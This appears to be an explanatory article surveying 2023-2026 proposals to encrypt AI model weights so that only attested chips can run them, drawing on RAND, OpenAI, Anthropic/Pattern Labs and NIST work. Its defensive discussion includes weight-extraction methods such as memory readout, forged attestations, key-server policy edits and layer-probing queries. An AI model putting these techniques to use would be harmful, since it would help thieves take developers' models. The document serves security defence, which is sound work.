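# Proposals to lock AI model weights to specific hardware, 2023 to 2026

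## How encryption can tie model weights to particular chips

Hardware-bound weights are AI model weights encrypted so that only designated chips can decrypt and run them. The chips may be on a list, or they may qualify by proving what they are and what code they are running. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers in computer security, AI governance and treaty verification each proposed versions of the idea. The proposals mostly use standard cryptography. The harder problems are building hardware that can keep a secret from whoever physically possesses it and deciding who holds the keys.

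### Why a copied file is enough

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Running the finished model, called inference, means putting an input through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and this arithmetic gives the same result on anyone's computer.

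Anyone who copies a model's weights file can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers are multiplied together. RAND estimated at the time that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or enforce a usage policy on it. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a competitor could also fine-tune the stolen model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

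Leaks of this kind are also permanent. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Frontier weights run to terabytes, however, which helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password.

### Why encrypting the disk fails

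Disk encryption protects model weights if someone pulls a drive out of a rack, and encrypted connections protect them on their way between machines. Neither protects the weights while the model is in use, because the multiplications require the unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judges it too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed required. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same gap in cloud computing generally, where providers encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it for processing.

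For AI models the gap lasts a long time, because a server loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) when the service starts and keeps them there, unchanged, while it answers perhaps millions of requests. Jain and colleagues add that the usual serving software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order. Someone who obtains only the raw memory contents can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape it has.

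In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) showed that model weights can be read from memory with little effort. Naskar loaded three small networks onto an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact board whose main processor and AI accelerator share one memory, then located the weights and read them out using ordinary administrator rights, without exploiting a software flaw. Every byte matched the original. The result does not carry over directly to data-centre GPUs, whose separate memory is harder to reach, but disk encryption would not have protected the weights in memory on either kind of hardware.

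### The common mechanism

The solution is to decrypt the weights only where the machine's operator cannot see them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Confidential computing protects data during processing by keeping it inside a TEE that can prove what it is. This proof, called attestation, is a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the code it is running.

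Tying model weights to particular chips depends on public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign a statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A chip key is a private key stored inside a chip, whether it is used to prove the chip's identity or to decrypt other keys.

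1. The owner of the model generates a random weight key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary storage. It is common to encrypt ("wrap") the weight key in turn with a second key. The second key can stay in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys internally and does not give them out.

2. The chip attests. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on Nvidia's H100 GPU, much of whose design is undocumented. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture. The chip combines that secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive a signing key, and with this it signs a report of 64 records, which include digital fingerprints of components such as the firmware and the configuration.

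3. A verifier checks the report. For the H100 it follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and queries an Nvidia service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia supplies. One mismatch and the chip fails.

4. If the check succeeds, a key server sends the weight key to the device. This is key release. The program inside the TEE has already generated a fresh key pair and put the public half into its attestation, so the server can encrypt the weight key to that public half. An eavesdropper on the line gets nothing useful. In the worked example that Bartock and colleagues give, a key broker and a separate key management system each apply their own policy before the weight key moves.

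5. The program recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside the protected boundary. For a large model the boundary has to take in the main processor and several GPUs, so the links between them need encryption as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes both the processor-to-GPU link and the GPU-to-GPU links as encrypted when Nvidia's confidential mode is on.

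6. The model runs. Prompts go in and answers come out, and the weights stay where they are.

Attestation establishes which program is running, but not whether that program can be trusted with the weights. Because the program can decrypt them, a carelessly written or malicious version could send them out through the same channel as the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code, rebuild the program independently, and confirm that the result matches what is running.

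"Inside the boundary" also suggests slightly more protection than current GPUs provide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal as keeping the weights encrypted at all times, even against attackers who have broken into the servers. But Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works, and Jain and colleagues note that the hardware controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt its contents. This stops an intruder in the operating system, which is most of its purpose, but it may not stop an attacker who has a laboratory and physical possession of the chip.

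### Listed chips, or any chip that meets a policy

Proposals differ over how the owner decides which chips get the weight key.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, which is to encrypt the weights to the public keys of the chips that will later run them. In practice, the owner encrypts the large weight file once, then wraps (encrypts) the small weight key separately for each chip. Naskar's design, which so far exists only on paper and in simulation, does this for small devices. The developer encrypts a 256-bit weight key, bundled with a fingerprint identifying the approved application, to one device's public key. The matching private key is fused into the chip, where only a secure enclave can use it. At the shorter of the two key lengths Naskar allows, each wrapped key takes up 256 bytes, so supporting 10,000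 chips would add about 2.6 megabytes to the model. The wrapped keys travel with the file, so a chip can decrypt the weights without contacting anyone.

Alternatively, the owner can write a policy for a key server to apply. Bartock and colleagues describe policies that can require an approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware, and can take revocations into account. The server gives the key to any device whose attestation meets the policy's conditions, including devices built after the owner wrote the policy.

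The two approaches differ when a chip burns out and has to be replaced. With a list, the other chips keep working because each has its own wrapped copy of the weight key, but the replacement cannot run the model until someone with access to the key wraps it for that chip. An owner who had destroyed every copy of the key except the wrapped ones would lose the model when the last listed chip failed. With a policy, the replacement can run the model once it passes attestation. However, a machine that restarts while the key server is unreachable cannot run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest making use of this dependence for especially risky models by keeping the key server offline by default and connecting it only when a service needs to decrypt the weights.

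Lists of approved chips appear weakest when a chip is stolen. The stolen chip still contains its chip key, and its wrapped copy of the weight key is stored with the encrypted file. A thief who has both the chip and those stored files can keep decrypting that version of the model for as long as the chip works. Removing the chip from the list protects only later versions, which the owner can encrypt under a new weight key that is not wrapped for the stolen chip.

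With a policy, the owner can block a stolen device at the key server, and a machine that has lost power must request the key again. But a stolen chip can still pass attestation, which verifies the chip's identity and the software it is running, not who has it or where it is. Until somebody notices the theft and blocks the chip, the server will release the key as before, provided the thief can reach the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if a policy isn't kept up to date, attackers could bring back a retired version of the protected program with a known flaw and use it to obtain a key that the policy still allows it to receive.

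The two approaches can be combined. Each H100 has its own identity, so a key server's policy can include a list of individual chips. This limits access to the listed chips and makes it possible to cut one off, but it also involves the administrative work of both approaches.

### A one-terabyte model

Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or about 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The weight key is 32 bytes.

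A thief can copy a one-terabyte encrypted file over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours, if nobody interrupts. The thief can't read the file without the key, but can store it and wait for a breach of the key server or an advance in codebreaking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk as "harvest now, decrypt later." A large quantum computer would threaten the RSA method that Naskar uses to wrap weight keys well before it threatened the encryption of the weights themselves. If the scheme uses a list of wrapped keys, the thief may well have copied them along with the file.

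Next the thief steals a complete server that is big enough to hold the model. Unplugging it wipes the weights and the weight key from working memory. Whether the server can decrypt the model when it restarts depends on the kind of binding. If the binding uses a list of permitted chips that includes the server's, and the wrapped keys are on its disk, the server can decrypt the model without outside help. The thief can then use the model, but only through the approved program, and still cannot read the weights. If a policy governs release of the key, the server has only the encrypted file and must request the key, which it can get only if the owner has not already blocked it. In both cases the thief can also take the chips apart without time pressure, and how well they resist physical attack is a large, separate question.

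Finally, suppose the thief extracts the weight key. The 32-byte key is useless on its own, but with it the thief can decrypt the file copied earlier and recover the whole model. The model is then no longer bound to particular chips and will run on any adequate hardware of any make. Changing the key afterwards protects only copies that the thief does not already have.

Once a copy of the encrypted weights is loose, a thief needs only the 32-byte key that decrypts them. The file's size, which RAND counted in the defender's favour because a terabyte is hard to smuggle out of a building, no longer helps. The thief could get the weight key by breaking a participating chip, so a scheme with thousands of chips is about as strong as the easiest of them to break. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the scheme would survive physical extraction of a chip's private key unless manufacturers harden the chips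 substantially. If the weight key is wrapped for each chip on a list, one extracted chip key is enough to unwrap it. Where a server instead releases the weight key to any chip that satisfies a policy, a thief holding the keys that sign a chip's attestations could forge one for an unprotected machine, and the server would send the weight key to that machine.

### What binding leaves open

Even if every part of the scheme works, the model still answers anyone who has permission to use it. A user who gets it to help with a cyberattack doesn't need the weights, and the chip performs the same multiplications for harmful and harmless requests.

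A rival can also collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. It may even be possible to calculate weights from answers. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary paid access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how plausible such attacks are, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

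Binding does nothing about unencrypted copies made before the weights were encrypted, which may be its most serious gap. Training leaves intermediate versions behind, engineers make backups, and researchers' temporary copies outlast their projects. Companies do lose track of data on this scale. RAND notes that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential material, including employees' workstation backups, through one overly permissive access token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, or train the model inside a TEE so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside one.

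### Three literatures

Work on security aims to stop theft. It includes RAND's interim report of 2023, the full report of May 2024, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026). Work on treaty verification, which Scher and Thiergart surveyed in November 2024, aims to let states check that others are keeping an agreement. Work on governance, including *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), aims to make chips enforce rules about their own use.

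## Preventing theft with commercially available secure chips

In the security literature, the developer owns the weights and is protecting them from a thief, who may be a criminal, an employee or an intelligence service. The developer chooses the software and the keys, and needs cooperation only from the cloud company whose servers it rents. Most of the parts are already on sale. Theft prevention is therefore the least demanding use of hardware-bound weights, and probably the easiest to justify.

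### A file that has to stay online

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares model weights with other valuable digital secrets. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, can keep their master keys permanently offline and split them so that several people have to cooperate to use one. Cryptocurrency owners can use an offline "cold wallet". Weights, however, are of little use offline, because users have to reach the machines that run the model and researchers need the weights on their own systems to develop the next one. An attacker who takes over either set of machines may be able to steal the weights.

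Encryption is well suited to protecting model weights because they are a single large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across source code, messages and people's heads. An employee could give away some of that know-how in a short conversation, which encryption can't prevent.

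Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights from attackers who have already broken into the servers, whereas most security measures try to keep attackers out. Its value depends on how often attackers get in, and RAND has done the most detailed work on that question.

### RAND's attackers and defences

A 2023 interim report from RAND listed 40 "meaningfully distinct" ways to steal weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the report, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly matter to national security within two years. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, estimated that protecting the file containing the weights of the company's model, Claude, took up almost half of his job.

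William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, doubted that the effort was worthwhile. He told VentureBeat that it was "too late", because good models were already free to download and people knew how to train more. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. The disagreement is about future models. Locking up weights makes sense only if some models are much more valuable or dangerous than those anyone can download, and RAND limits its advice to models whose weights are worth securing.

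RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for the full report, according to its method chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. The rest were industry security experts, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists. The final list had 38 attack methods, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. RAND included a method if there was a record of its real use, if most of the experts who commented on it backed it, or if several experts said attackers had used it but the evidence had not become public.

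The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. The scores are rough. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average, and most experts commented on fewer than half the methods. The experts also agreed much more about criminals than about states.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

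| Attackers | Who they are | Defences | Some of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | SL1 | Best-effort encryption of the weights and a log of who accessed them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, with 256-bit encryption and keys in a key management system |
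| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | A small number of central copies, which authorised staff can use only through restricted interfaces |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | SL4 | Confidential computing "when available", and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
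| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, or inside specialised tamper-resistant devices |

Each class of attacker can do everything that the classes below it can, and each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. A measure is first included at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it defends against. Eight of the 38 attack methods were not feasible for OC1 to OC3 but were feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against them.

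RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The experts disagreed most about these two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

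RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4 because it assumes that a state's intelligence agency may have a large stock of software flaws that no one else has found. At SL3, staff already reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard, but software enforces that restriction. For the most critical points, RAND therefore wants hardware rather than software to enforce the rule that nobody reads the weights.

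### What RAND means by confidential computing

Turning on the confidential mode of a commercially available chip may not be enough to reach SL4, because RAND sets further conditions in an appendix entry headed "Security During Transport and Use".

RAND required the TEE to include protection against physical attacks but noted, citing an Nvidia document from July 2023, that the TEEs in GPUs then on sale did not. This is presumably part of the reason for the words "when available".

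The TEE must also generate the weight key and be the only place that stores it, so that no employee has a copy to give away. More commonly, the owner generates the key and stores it in an HSM or on a key server, where someone could bribe, trick or threaten administrators into using it.

Finally, the TEE must run only signed code that the developer has specified in advance and audited. The code may decrypt the weights, run inference and return the model's response. It must have no way to output the weights, the key or anything else that does not come directly from the model. This is hard to guarantee because code can leak weights without containing any instruction to copy them. RAND gives the example of a function that looks up a single weight by its position. Anyone who can call it often enough can collect the whole model. An engineer could also extract the weights using a program that scores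 the model's output with a formula the user chooses and returns the score.

RAND treats confidential computing as one layer among several. SL4 requires four security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Another measure is a hardware cap on how much data can leave the protected installation, for example 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or perhaps 260 words of plain text, shared among all the installation's users. The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

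RAND reports "overwhelming agreement" among experts on only two points, both of which many had raised independently: that sound, modern security foundations are important, and that confidential computing is the next strategic step for protecting weights. Experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce a company's productivity. Confidential computing may have avoided this dispute because ordinary users of a model would barely notice it.

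RAND judged that a correct implementation of confidential computing would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. But it found that the technology was "not production-ready" in mid-2024. In its summary, RAND listed confidential computing among eight urgent priorities for AI companies and said it was harder to implement than the other seven.

The agreement shows what well-placed people believed, but RAND did not test whether confidential computing stops any of the 38 methods. Several would clearly still work, including distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

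### OpenAI's call for trusted accelerators

OpenAI published its proposal on 3 May 2024, the same month as RAND's full report. The proposal lists six security measures, the first of which is "trusted computing for AI accelerators" (GPUs and similar chips). Ordinary processors had offered trusted hardware for years, but the first GPUs with confidential computing were then just reaching the market.

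OpenAI wants GPUs to be able to prove that they are genuine and unaltered. It also wants weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU, so that someone who breaks into the storage system or the host computer gets only ciphertext. Finally, it wants each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer can encrypt weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs. OpenAI writes that this, if fully realised, could mean that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties can decrypt the weights.

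Of the three properties, only individual identity protects against a thief who copies the encrypted file and buys the same model of GPU that the developer uses. The thief's GPU is genuine and unaltered, so a check of authenticity alone would not exclude it, but encrypting the weights to named chips would. RAND's conditions cover what happens inside the TEE and don't address this case. A developer could meet those conditions and also restrict the weights to named chips by having one TEE generate the weight key and wrap it for the chips on a list.

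OpenAI also considers that a thief may work for the cloud provider. In the post's second measure, which covers isolation between customers of the same cloud, OpenAI insists that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians must have no access to the weights, and neither must anyone who has stolen or corruptly obtained their credentials. Contracts and background checks help, but a company that rents its servers has few technical means of enforcing this other than confidential computing.

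OpenAI acknowledged that the approach might not work. It called the technology nascent and said that large models would need more investment in hardware and software. It also said that confidential computing on ordinary processors had suffered from vulnerabilities, and that the GPU versions should not be expected to be flawless. The post is more a request to chip makers and researchers than a design. It does not specify how a developer would manage the keys or how anyone would check the program that uses them.

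### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic tried to fill those gaps in a June 2025 paper. Irregular describes the paper as going beyond the "brief directions" in RAND's report. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the paper builds on RAND's view and does not independently confirm it.

The design involves three parties. The model owner has the weights, the user has private data to put into the model, and the service provider, typically a cloud company, has the computers. Each treats the other two as potential thieves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including every server, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The design is appealing because, if the weights are safe even then, the model owner no longer needs to find every weakness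 in the provider's systems.

The owner encrypts the model's architecture along with its weights. On the server, the provider's loader program starts an enclave (another name for a TEE). The enclave has no network connection of its own and communicates only through a narrow channel to the host. The encrypted model, the attestation and the weight key all pass through this channel.

The provider could take apart the program in the enclave, so the program cannot contain any of the owner's secrets. Everything confidential arrives only after attestation. The program also needs very little information about the particular model, so one well-designed program could run many models and would rarely need to change, which makes a thorough audit more affordable.

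### Where to keep the weight key

A key server spares employees from handling the weight key themselves, but anyone who can edit its policy can decrypt the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a possible attack on a developer that uses a standard Amazon cloud service as its key server. The attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and looks up which key protects them. The attacker then gains permission to decrypt the weights with one edit to the policy, even though the chips have worked perfectly.

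The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check attestations from enclaves, but the developer has to trust both the cloud company and its own account there. If the developer instead built a key server and ran it on its own machine, it would not have to trust the cloud company with the keys. It would then have to protect the keys itself, secure a connection over an outside network, and write software that validates attestations correctly. If a mistake in that software made the server accept a bad signature, the server would give the weight key to a malicious program.

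The third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so that the weight key never leaves it. This is the only one of the three that meets RAND's condition for SL4, but it is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers, so they lose the key when they shut down. The paper's workaround is an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in encrypted memory. An outage that stopped every such enclave would presumably destroy the key, and the developer would have to restart from another copy of the weights, which would need equally strong protection.

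### Two ways to protect the accelerator

The accelerator and the server's main processor are separate chips, so a TEE on the processor does not automatically cover the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two architectures.

One approach relies on the accelerator's own isolation, encryption and attestation. The paper's example is Nvidia's H100. In the purest version, only the accelerator can obtain the weight key. The main processor passes along encrypted data it cannot read, so its software doesn't need to run in a trusted execution environment. The accelerator itself remains exposed. A bug in its firmware might let the main processor read protected memory, or an attacker might turn its debugging features back on.

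Built-in security can also work with one TEE on the processor and another on the accelerator. The processor's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator, and sends them. This requires less of the accelerator, but the weights are readable in two places, and a serious flaw in either TEE could expose them.

The other architecture is for accelerators that lack their own confidential computing, or whose owners don't use it. It attaches the accelerator to an enclave on the main processor, and the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is "not airtight" and may be open to some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing. The accelerator must still isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools, so the approach does not secure every chip.

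A developer can have the hardware allow only the enclave to communicate with the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for this purpose. Treating an entire virtual machine as the TEE is simpler, and by definition puts the accelerator inside the boundary. However, the boundary then also includes the operating system and every service running on it, and a flaw in any of them might let an attacker in.

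Built-in security is the better architecture for preventing theft, and the version in which only the accelerator has access to the weights is the best in theory. However, the paper treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the connections between accelerators, which the developer of a large model has to protect separately.

### Fewer things to defend

Without confidential computing, a flaw almost anywhere in the software of a server that holds the weights may be enough for a thief to steal them. Confidential computing narrows the promising targets to the TEE hardware, the program inside it, the key server's policy, and the computers on which engineers build the program, though theft remains possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding the actual bug is a detail.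 By that standard, reducing the attack surface is a large gain, and it is the best argument for confidential computing.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks that come with the purchased components from those that the developer introduces, and they list many of the second kind. If the key server will release the weight key to an enclave in debugging mode, an attacker can probably extract the weights. A bug in the code that reads users' input could let an attacker take over the enclave with a specially written request. Weights are so large that encrypting many copies with the same key could exceed the amount of data for which the cipher is safe, a limit that most users of encryption never come near.

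The build computers are an especially attractive target, because malicious code planted there ends up inside the enclave with the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that developers downloaded tools for building enclaves on Intel processors from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone able to intercept the download could have added malware to the tools.

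Relying on so few parts is also risky, because if thousands of servers use the same chip and enclave program, one flaw in either affects all of them. RAND's requirement of four independent layers at SL4 is a sensible response, and a developer who treats the TEE as a replacement for the other three has misread the proposal.

### Obstacles in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked proposals for what the field of AI security should do next. The proposals came from interviews with senior experts, and 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the most promising ones at a workshop. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and permission systems for AI agents.

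Confidential computing did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a ranking that weighs importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing. Seven further experts judged the difficulty of each priority. Confidential computing may have missed the top ten because it is hard, or because enough people are already working on it. Both explanations are plausible, since RAND had already called it the hardest of its urgent priorities, and Gekker and colleagues mention joint projects between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon.

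The agenda is not fully independent of the RAND report, which weakens it as a second opinion. Five of its 12 authors either wrote the RAND report or are among the experts whom RAND thanks by name. Three work for Irregular, whose researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop, as the paper discloses. However, the ranking comes from the workshop participants rather than the authors. The account of obstacles comes from the specialists who wrote the individual chapters, and they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties of something they recommend.

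Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. One reason is that attestations have no common format. A server may combine an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU, each with its own way of proving its state, so every developer has to write software that understands both. Gekker and colleagues suggest a shared format and shared tools for checking attestations.

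Managing keys at scale is another obstacle. The chapter explains little about it, but the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design shows what it involves. Each new version of the enclave program requires a change to the key server's policy so that the server accepts the new version and rejects the old one. The developer should also avoid protecting too many copies of a model with one key. This is manageable for a handful of servers, but across a global service it becomes a large operation in which a single outdated rule could expose the weights.

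TEEs also make it harder for developers to monitor their own systems. When a server malfunctions, engineers normally inspect its memory and watch the program run, which a TEE is designed to prevent. Gekker and colleagues cite a lack of monitoring tools that work within these limits and uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside the enclave. A security team that suspects a break-in may be unable to tell whether the problem is in the program holding the weights.

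Training may be the most serious omission. Nearly all the work so far concerns inference, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude training from their design. But Gekker and colleagues point out that training systems hold equally sensitive material, including private data, unpublished methods and intermediate versions of the weights.

Research is difficult to fit into a TEE for a more basic reason: researchers constantly change their code and often need to look at the weights themselves. Inference can be audited because it needs only one fixed program with a narrow output. RAND observed that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access to the weights, and so fail even the SL3 rules. For SL5, it expected training, and at least the research that requires direct access to the weights, to happen on a completely isolated network.

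## Purpose-built devices and data centres for weights

Training and research can be moved onto an isolated network, but a model that has to answer outside users is harder to protect from theft by the most capable states. Several researchers have concluded that general-purpose servers are unlikely ever to be secure enough for such a model, however many controls are added. They propose devices, or whole data centres, that can run a model and do almost nothing else.

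### Too many parts to check

A GPU can run any program its owner writes for it, and the server around it adds an operating system, drivers and network cards. Attackers can exploit any of this flexibility, most of which inference doesn't need. Gekker and colleagues write that even the most advanced deployments of trusted execution environments (TEEs) depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights.

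In its 2024 report, RAND already treated general-purpose hardware as untrustworthy at security-critical points from SL4 upwards. It said that auditing of hardware code was particularly lacking for GPUs and network cards. It also expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict security review because it relies on so much outside code.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the 2024 treaty survey, also co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants US AI companies to have the option of SL5. In *Security*, a talk to policymakers and researchers, Thiergart (2025) argued that added complexity gives attackers more to target, so SL5 requires radically simpler systems. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses a data centre must prevent, then removed every step and feature it could do without. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose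 equipment "has limited upside".

A reasonable objection to purpose-built devices is that few outsiders have handled them, so they could contain flaws that nobody has looked for. Researchers around the world attack Nvidia's and Intel's chips, and the makers fix much of what they find. Purpose-built hardware is safer only if it is simple enough to check thoroughly, so its advocates rely on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Gekker and colleagues consider such a proof impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors, but more realistic for a chip with a small, fixed set of instructions.

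### What RAND required in 2024

At SL5, RAND allowed only two places for a copy of the weights.

One proposal is a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff may carry data out only rarely, after several people have reviewed it, and on encrypted media that hold less than a hundredth of the weights. The total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model stored at two bytes per weight would take 20 months. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to four bits, which would shrink the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to five months, so the human review matters more than the cap.

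RAND also described a variant of the hardware security module (HSM) for machine learning. It would guard the weights themselves, not just the key that decrypts them, in the way an ordinary HSM guards a key. The device would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and its circuits would enforce those limits so that they did not depend on signed software alone. RAND expected every production service to run on such devices. A model trained on the isolated network could leave that network only inside one of them.

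RAND judged a purpose-built device for weights far more robust than anything else in its report. It drew an analogy with the master keys of certificate authorities, which are extremely sensitive but support a service used at huge scale. If weights were kept in such a device, even a group of employees acting together could reach them only through the few operations the device allows.

SL5 also forbids any backup route to the keys, so if the owner loses a key, the data it protects is permanently lost. RAND accepted this risk because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. An owner would presumably keep the model in several devices as insurance, though each device is another target. RAND also put security ahead of availability, so staff may not break a security rule even to restore a service that is down.

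RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It left open how the devices would pass weights to one another when demand rose, and how to stop a user from reconstructing weights from the model's answers. RAND specified that the enclosure should meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels. RAND added that compliance might not be enough and that developers should consult national security agencies.

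### Inside the secure weight module

By July 2026 the idea had a new name, the secure weight module (SWM), and a more detailed outline. Gekker and colleagues describe an inference accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The module is still a proposal, and they expect the complete version to be several years from production.

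The developer would first check the module's attestation, much as it would a GPU's, but with far less software to measure. Gekker and colleagues do not settle who should hold the scheme's keys.

The developer would then load the weights into a write-once store, so nobody could later change them or replace them with a doctored version. A new version of the model would need a new store, and perhaps a new device. RAND's 2024 device, by contrast, could fine-tune a model.

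The module would keep prompts, intermediate results and answers in a working memory separate from the weights. On a GPU, a program with the right permissions can copy data from one address to another, including from the weights to an output. In the module, only fixed data paths would connect the two memories, and none would let a program copy weights into the working memory.

The arithmetic still has to combine weights with inputs, which could leak the weights. If a user could feed one layer of the model a list of zeros containing a single 1, multiplying the layer's weights by that list would return one column of the weights exactly. Repeating this with the 1 in each position would reveal the whole layer. Fixed paths therefore also need a restricted set of instructions. The module would perform only the operations that inference requires, and it must not let users run a single layer on inputs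 of their choice or read the intermediate results.

Gekker and colleagues add several defences against subtler attacks. Parts of the chip that share data lines would take turns in fixed time slots, so that an attacker could not use delays in one part to learn about another. Memory references would carry a cryptographic tag that exposes tampering, and the hardware would check that operations run in a permitted order. A separate integrity monitor would continuously check for invalid operations and raise a fault if it found one.

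Finally, if the enclosure detected an attempt to open or probe it, the module would erase its secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such self-erasing memory as a subject for future research on AI chips. Erasing a terabyte from permanent storage might take long enough for an attacker to stop it. A practical module would probably keep the weights encrypted and erase only the 32-byte weight key, using the same basic mechanism as other hardware-bound weights.

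Tamper response creates a new weakness, because anyone who can trigger it can destroy the copy of the model it protects. A state that cannot steal a rival's model might try to wipe it instead. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow sharply as AI takes over AI research, and a module with no backup keys would make the damage harder to repair.

### Heat, size and time

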